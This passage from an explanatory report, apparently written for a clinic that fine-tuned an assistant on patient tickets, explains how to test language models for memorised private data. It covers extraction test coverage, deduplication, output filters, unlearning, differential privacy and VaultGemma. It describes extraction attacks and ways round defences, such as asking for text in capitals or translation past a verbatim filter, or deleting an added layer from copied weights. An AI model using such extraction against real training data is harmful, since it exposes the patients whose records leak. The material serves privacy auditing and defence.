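- what the tester knew beforehand, and how much time and money the test took, since the EDPB's test depends on what an attacker could reasonably do.

The clinic should also add the name of the person who ran the test. It needs to reconsider when to delete the unredacted evidence, because an authority or a court may ask for the original replies long after the clinic has retrained the model.

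## What does a test that finds nothing establish?

A test that finds nothing shows only that one procedure, run on one set of records or stores, revealed no exposure. The model may still have memorised records, and someone may still be able to read the stored data. How reassuring that result is depends on what the test covered, and testers can sometimes quantify that coverage.

### What a clean query test covers

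Cooper and colleagues define an extraction procedure by five choices: the model, the method of picking tokens, the prompts, the score, and the rule for deciding what counts as memorised. A different choice can change the result greatly. El Zein and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince* and found two extractable passages with greedy decoding and 50-token prefixes. They found 15 with sampling, and 320 with both sampling and 80-token prefixes. The 80-token prefixes left only 20 tokens to complete, so some of those matches may be predictable text.

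The size of the sample sets another limit. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 records at random from a large collection and extracts none. If the true extraction rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. A quick way to get the same answer is to divide three by the number of records:

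| Records tested, with none extracted | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

For the clinic's 10,000 tickets, a rate of 0.1% would still mean ten exposed tickets. If the assistant could reproduce only one ticket, a random sample of 3,000 would miss it 70% of the time. Finding nothing in the sample doesn't show whether a rare record outside it is exposed, so a clinic that has the weights should test every ticket.

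The limit also covers only records that the procedure would have caught. A ticket that appears in 1% of replies will go undetected in ten tries about 90% of the time. If the procedure catches only half of the extractable tickets it tries, the upper limit doubles to 0.2%. Canaries can help show when a procedure misses records, because a test that fails to find an invented ticket planted ten times is unlikely to find a real one. No realistic number of queries will reveal text that the model has memorised but almost never produces.

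Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found no personal information in the outputs it classed as memorised, but it describes the rate as low and "below our detection thresholds" rather than zero. The clinic could be more specific: "We tried 3,000 randomly chosen tickets ten times each through the chat window, using the first 12 words as the prompt, and found no match within five edits."

### What a clean storage test covers

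A storage test that finds no exposure establishes this only for the stores on the tester's list, the identities the tester tried and the settings on that day. The tester can usually check every listed store under every one of those identities, so there is no sampling error. For example, nine stores and four identities require only 36 checks.

A tester can't extrapolate the result to stores missing from the list, because forgotten copies are not a random sample of all copies. They may well be less secure, since nobody looks after them. The result also doesn't cover identities the tester didn't try, such as a former contractor whose account still works, or sharing links the tester never found.

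Settings can change within a day of a test. A tester who tried Microsoft's sharing link just after it expired would have found that it didn't work, but someone extended it the next day. The clinic can therefore check its permission settings automatically every day.

### What each fix does to memorised text

After a query finding, the clinic repairs the fault and tests again. The surest repair is to retrain without the record and its near-copies, starting from a model that never trained on them. Other fixes may prevent some memorisation in a new model, or leave the record in the parameters and make it harder to extract:

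| Fix | Effect on the memorised record | How to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates and retrain | Makes the new model less likely to memorise it | Run the prefix test on the new model, including records that used to have copies |
| Scrub private details and retrain | Removes the details that the software caught | Search the final training file for private details, then prompt the new model for them |
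| Block verbatim output | Hides it | Repeat the old prompts, then ask for the text in capitals or in translation |
| Unlearning | Often only hides it | Sample many replies and compare them with those of a model that never trained on the record |
| Add a layer after training | Hides it | Vary the prefix length and the method of picking tokens |

Later fine-tuning can also bring back text that a fix had suppressed.

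### Removing duplicates and scrubbing records

Exact copies are common in large training collections. *Merlin* cites rates of 6.7% for C4, a collection of web pages, and 18.6% for RealNews, a collection of news articles.

Removing copies reduces memorisation but does not end it. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to predict which records a model will memorise. For Pythia 1.4B and a set of chat logs, the number of copies predicted this very well (AUC 0.96), and better than a measure of how well the model predicted the text (0.79). But the main experiments used data without exact or near-duplicates, and the models still memorised some of it.

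The result also depends on what counts as a duplicate. The same study splits each record into overlapping runs of five tokens and treats two records as near-duplicates if they share at least 80% of the distinct runs in the pair. A 100-token ticket has 96 such runs. If staff send the same reply to two patients and change one token, such as a name, the replies share 91 of 101 distinct runs, or 90%, and the program catches them. If they change three widely separated tokens, such as a name, a date and a complaint, the replies share only 81 of 111, or 73%, and both stay in the training data.

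Scrubbing means deleting or replacing private details before training. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) compares deleting records that contain repeated email addresses with reducing the repetition while keeping the dataset the same size. Either method could help the clinic with details that have a fixed format, but neither would catch private details in free text.

### Blocking verbatim output

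A filter can compare each reply with the training records and block any exact match. The filter takes effect at once and needs no retraining, so it is a sensible temporary measure while the clinic prepares a new model.

An exact-match output filter is a poor permanent safeguard, as *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) argues. Models can reproduce some passages with small differences, as Llama 2 70B did with *The Great Gatsby*, and the filter would let these through. Someone who has copied the model's weights can also run the model without the filter.

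### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a trained model's parameters to make it less likely to output chosen records while preserving its other abilities. It takes much less compute than retraining, but a test that uses ordinary greedy decoding can make it look more successful than it is.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, trained a small Llama model on facts about 200 invented authors and then used several unlearning methods to make it forget 20 of them. They generated 200 answers to each question about those 20 and estimated how often at least one of 128 answers would reveal the fact:

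| Model | One answer | At least one of 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| After GradDiff | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| After NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| After BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| After RULE-GradDiff, the study's own method | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 62.2% |

These figures come from sampling that let the program pick any token. With settings close to greedy decoding, extra answers revealed little that the first had not.

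The retrained model's results suggest that Reisizadeh and colleagues go too far in concluding that almost all existing methods fail to make a model forget. That model was not trained on the 20 authors, yet it would give a correct answer at least once in 128 tries for 62.2% of the questions, presumably because many answers are easy to guess. On this measure, GradDiff and NPO leave clear signs of the original training, because their rates are well above the retrained model's, but BLUR-NPO does not.

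RULE-GradDiff has the opposite problem, with a rate so far below the retrained model's that the method seems to have taught the model to avoid the correct answers. An attacker might notice that the model almost never gives a particular answer and work out why.

Inspecting a model's internal values can reveal information that does not appear in its answers. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found that a simple calculation on these values could still recover information about data the model was meant to have forgotten. Models that retained more of this information tended to be more vulnerable to known reconstruction attacks.

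*New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) describes a more formal check developed by Google, a statistical test for evidence that two sets of observations come from different distributions. A tester could use it to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one, but *Machine unlearning* (Nachez) reports that Google has not yet validated it on language models. If the test found no difference, that finding would have the same limits as other negative results.

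### Adding a layer after training

El Zein and colleagues add a layer to a finished model, just before the step that turns the model's internal values into token probabilities. The layer compresses those values and, during training, adds random noise to them. It is meant to remove the fine detail needed for exact recall while keeping the general meaning.

To check that the compression itself made a difference, they also trained an ordinary layer in the same position. The table shows how many passages Llama 3.1 8B could produce with a probability of at least 0.1%:

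| Book | Original model | With an ordinary layer | With the compressing layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 | 502 | 106 |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 | 556 | 48 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | 1,485 | 974 | 351 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 | 1,219 | 957 |

The compressing layer did better than the ordinary layer on every book, but the ordinary layer achieved about 70% of the reduction for *Animal Farm*. The benefit was much smaller for *Crime and Punishment*, so the improvement varies by text.

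Both models lost some quality and speed. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 64.0 to 59.8, and each token took 9.7% longer to generate. Qwen3-8B's score barely changed (49.7 to 49.5), and it slowed by 9.0%.

A retest with the wrong settings would make the layer seem to prevent all extraction. On *Half-Blood Prince*, the greedy test with 50-token prefixes found no passages after the change, but sampling with 80-token prefixes found 163, about half as many as before. El Zein and colleagues acknowledge that they reduced extraction but did not show that they had removed anything from the parameters. Someone who copied the clinic's model files could delete the extra layer and get the original model back.

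### How differential privacy limits every attack

Differential privacy is the only fix here that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, so it has to be part of the training. The usual method works like this:

1. The training program picks a random batch of records.
2. It calculates separately how each record would change the model's parameters.
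3. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit.
4. It adds the changes together, adds random noise and updates the parameters.

Two numbers describe the strength of the guarantee. Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely any outcome can become when a record is in the training data, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases that break this limit. For any membership inference attack, the guarantee means:

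true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.39. If the attacker wrongly accuses 1% of records that were not in the training data, they can correctly identify at most about 7.4% of those that were, provided δ is negligible. The limit weakens quickly as ε grows:

| ε | Highest true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
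|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | Almost no limit |

The same rule limits extraction. If an attacker has a one in a billion chance of guessing a patient's reference number from a model that never trained on it, training on it with ε = 2 can raise that chance to at most about seven in a billion, plus δ.

Unlike a clean test result, the guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and it holds even if the attacker has the weights. But it depends on the software being correct, so the clinic should still run a canary test to look for mistakes.

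### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, an open-weight model with one billion parameters. Sinha and McKenna (2025) describe it as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), lists an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most about one in nine billion.

The guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person or a document. Google split long documents across several sequences, packed short ones together, and sampled some documents up to seven times. Each repeated sequence counts as a separate unit. If a record appears in two sequences, the effective ε doubles to 4 and the limit in the example above rises from 7.4% to 55%; with three copies, there is almost no limit.

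Sinha and McKenna say the model retains essentially nothing of a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many sequences. They recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit when the developer knows which data belongs to which user. The clinic knows which tickets belong to which patient, so it should protect each patient's tickets as one unit.

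Google prompted VaultGemma with 50-token prefixes from about a million training samples, and none of its continuations matched the original text exactly or within an edit distance of 10%. All the earlier Gemma models had detectable memorisation. If the samples were close to random, VaultGemma's memorisation rate is below about three in a million. But its training data contained 13 trillion tokens, enough for 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so even that rate would allow nearly 400,000 memorised passages.

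A more targeted test did find matches. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi chose 14,460 passages that each appeared at least five times in The Pile, a public training collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same mixture without differential privacy. With five tries, the rates rose to 9.8% and 13.6%.

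This does not contradict Google's guarantee, which gives little protection to text with that many copies. Some of the matches may also not be memorised, because Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data and made no matched comparison. But one example is hard to explain without memorisation, because the model was given the first half of a cryptographic hash and produced the second half, which nobody could predict from ordinary language.

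### What differential privacy costs

VaultGemma is noticeably less capable than similar models without this protection. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, also had it write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of its claims that were correct. The first three rows below come from Google's report and the last from their study:

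| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims in science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, which has a newer design. The science result is still striking because VaultGemma had probably trained on those articles, while GPT-2 predates them.

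The clinic could instead use differential privacy only for fine-tuning, which would protect its tickets but not the supplier's general training data. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Without differential privacy, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the model's claims about recent AI topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differential privacy at ε = 8, accuracy was 31.6%, so the model gained nothing measurable from the new facts.

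An assistant trained this way might learn the style of the clinic's replies but invent its opening hours. The clinic could put such facts in the retrieval store, where they need no protection.

### When to repeat the tests

The clinic should repeat a test whenever something it depended on changes:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, including an update by the supplier | The full query test |
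| New fine-tuning data | The query test on old and new tickets, the canary test, and the storage test on every new copy |
| New store, supplier or sharing arrangement | The storage test under every identity |
| New or altered filter | The query test with the filter on, including requests for altered text, and with it off where possible |

The tester should repeat the old prompts to check that earlier repairs still work, and add a new random sample because a repair may work only for the prompts from the last test. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the clinic should ask for a version that will not change or run a short set of prompts every week to detect changes.
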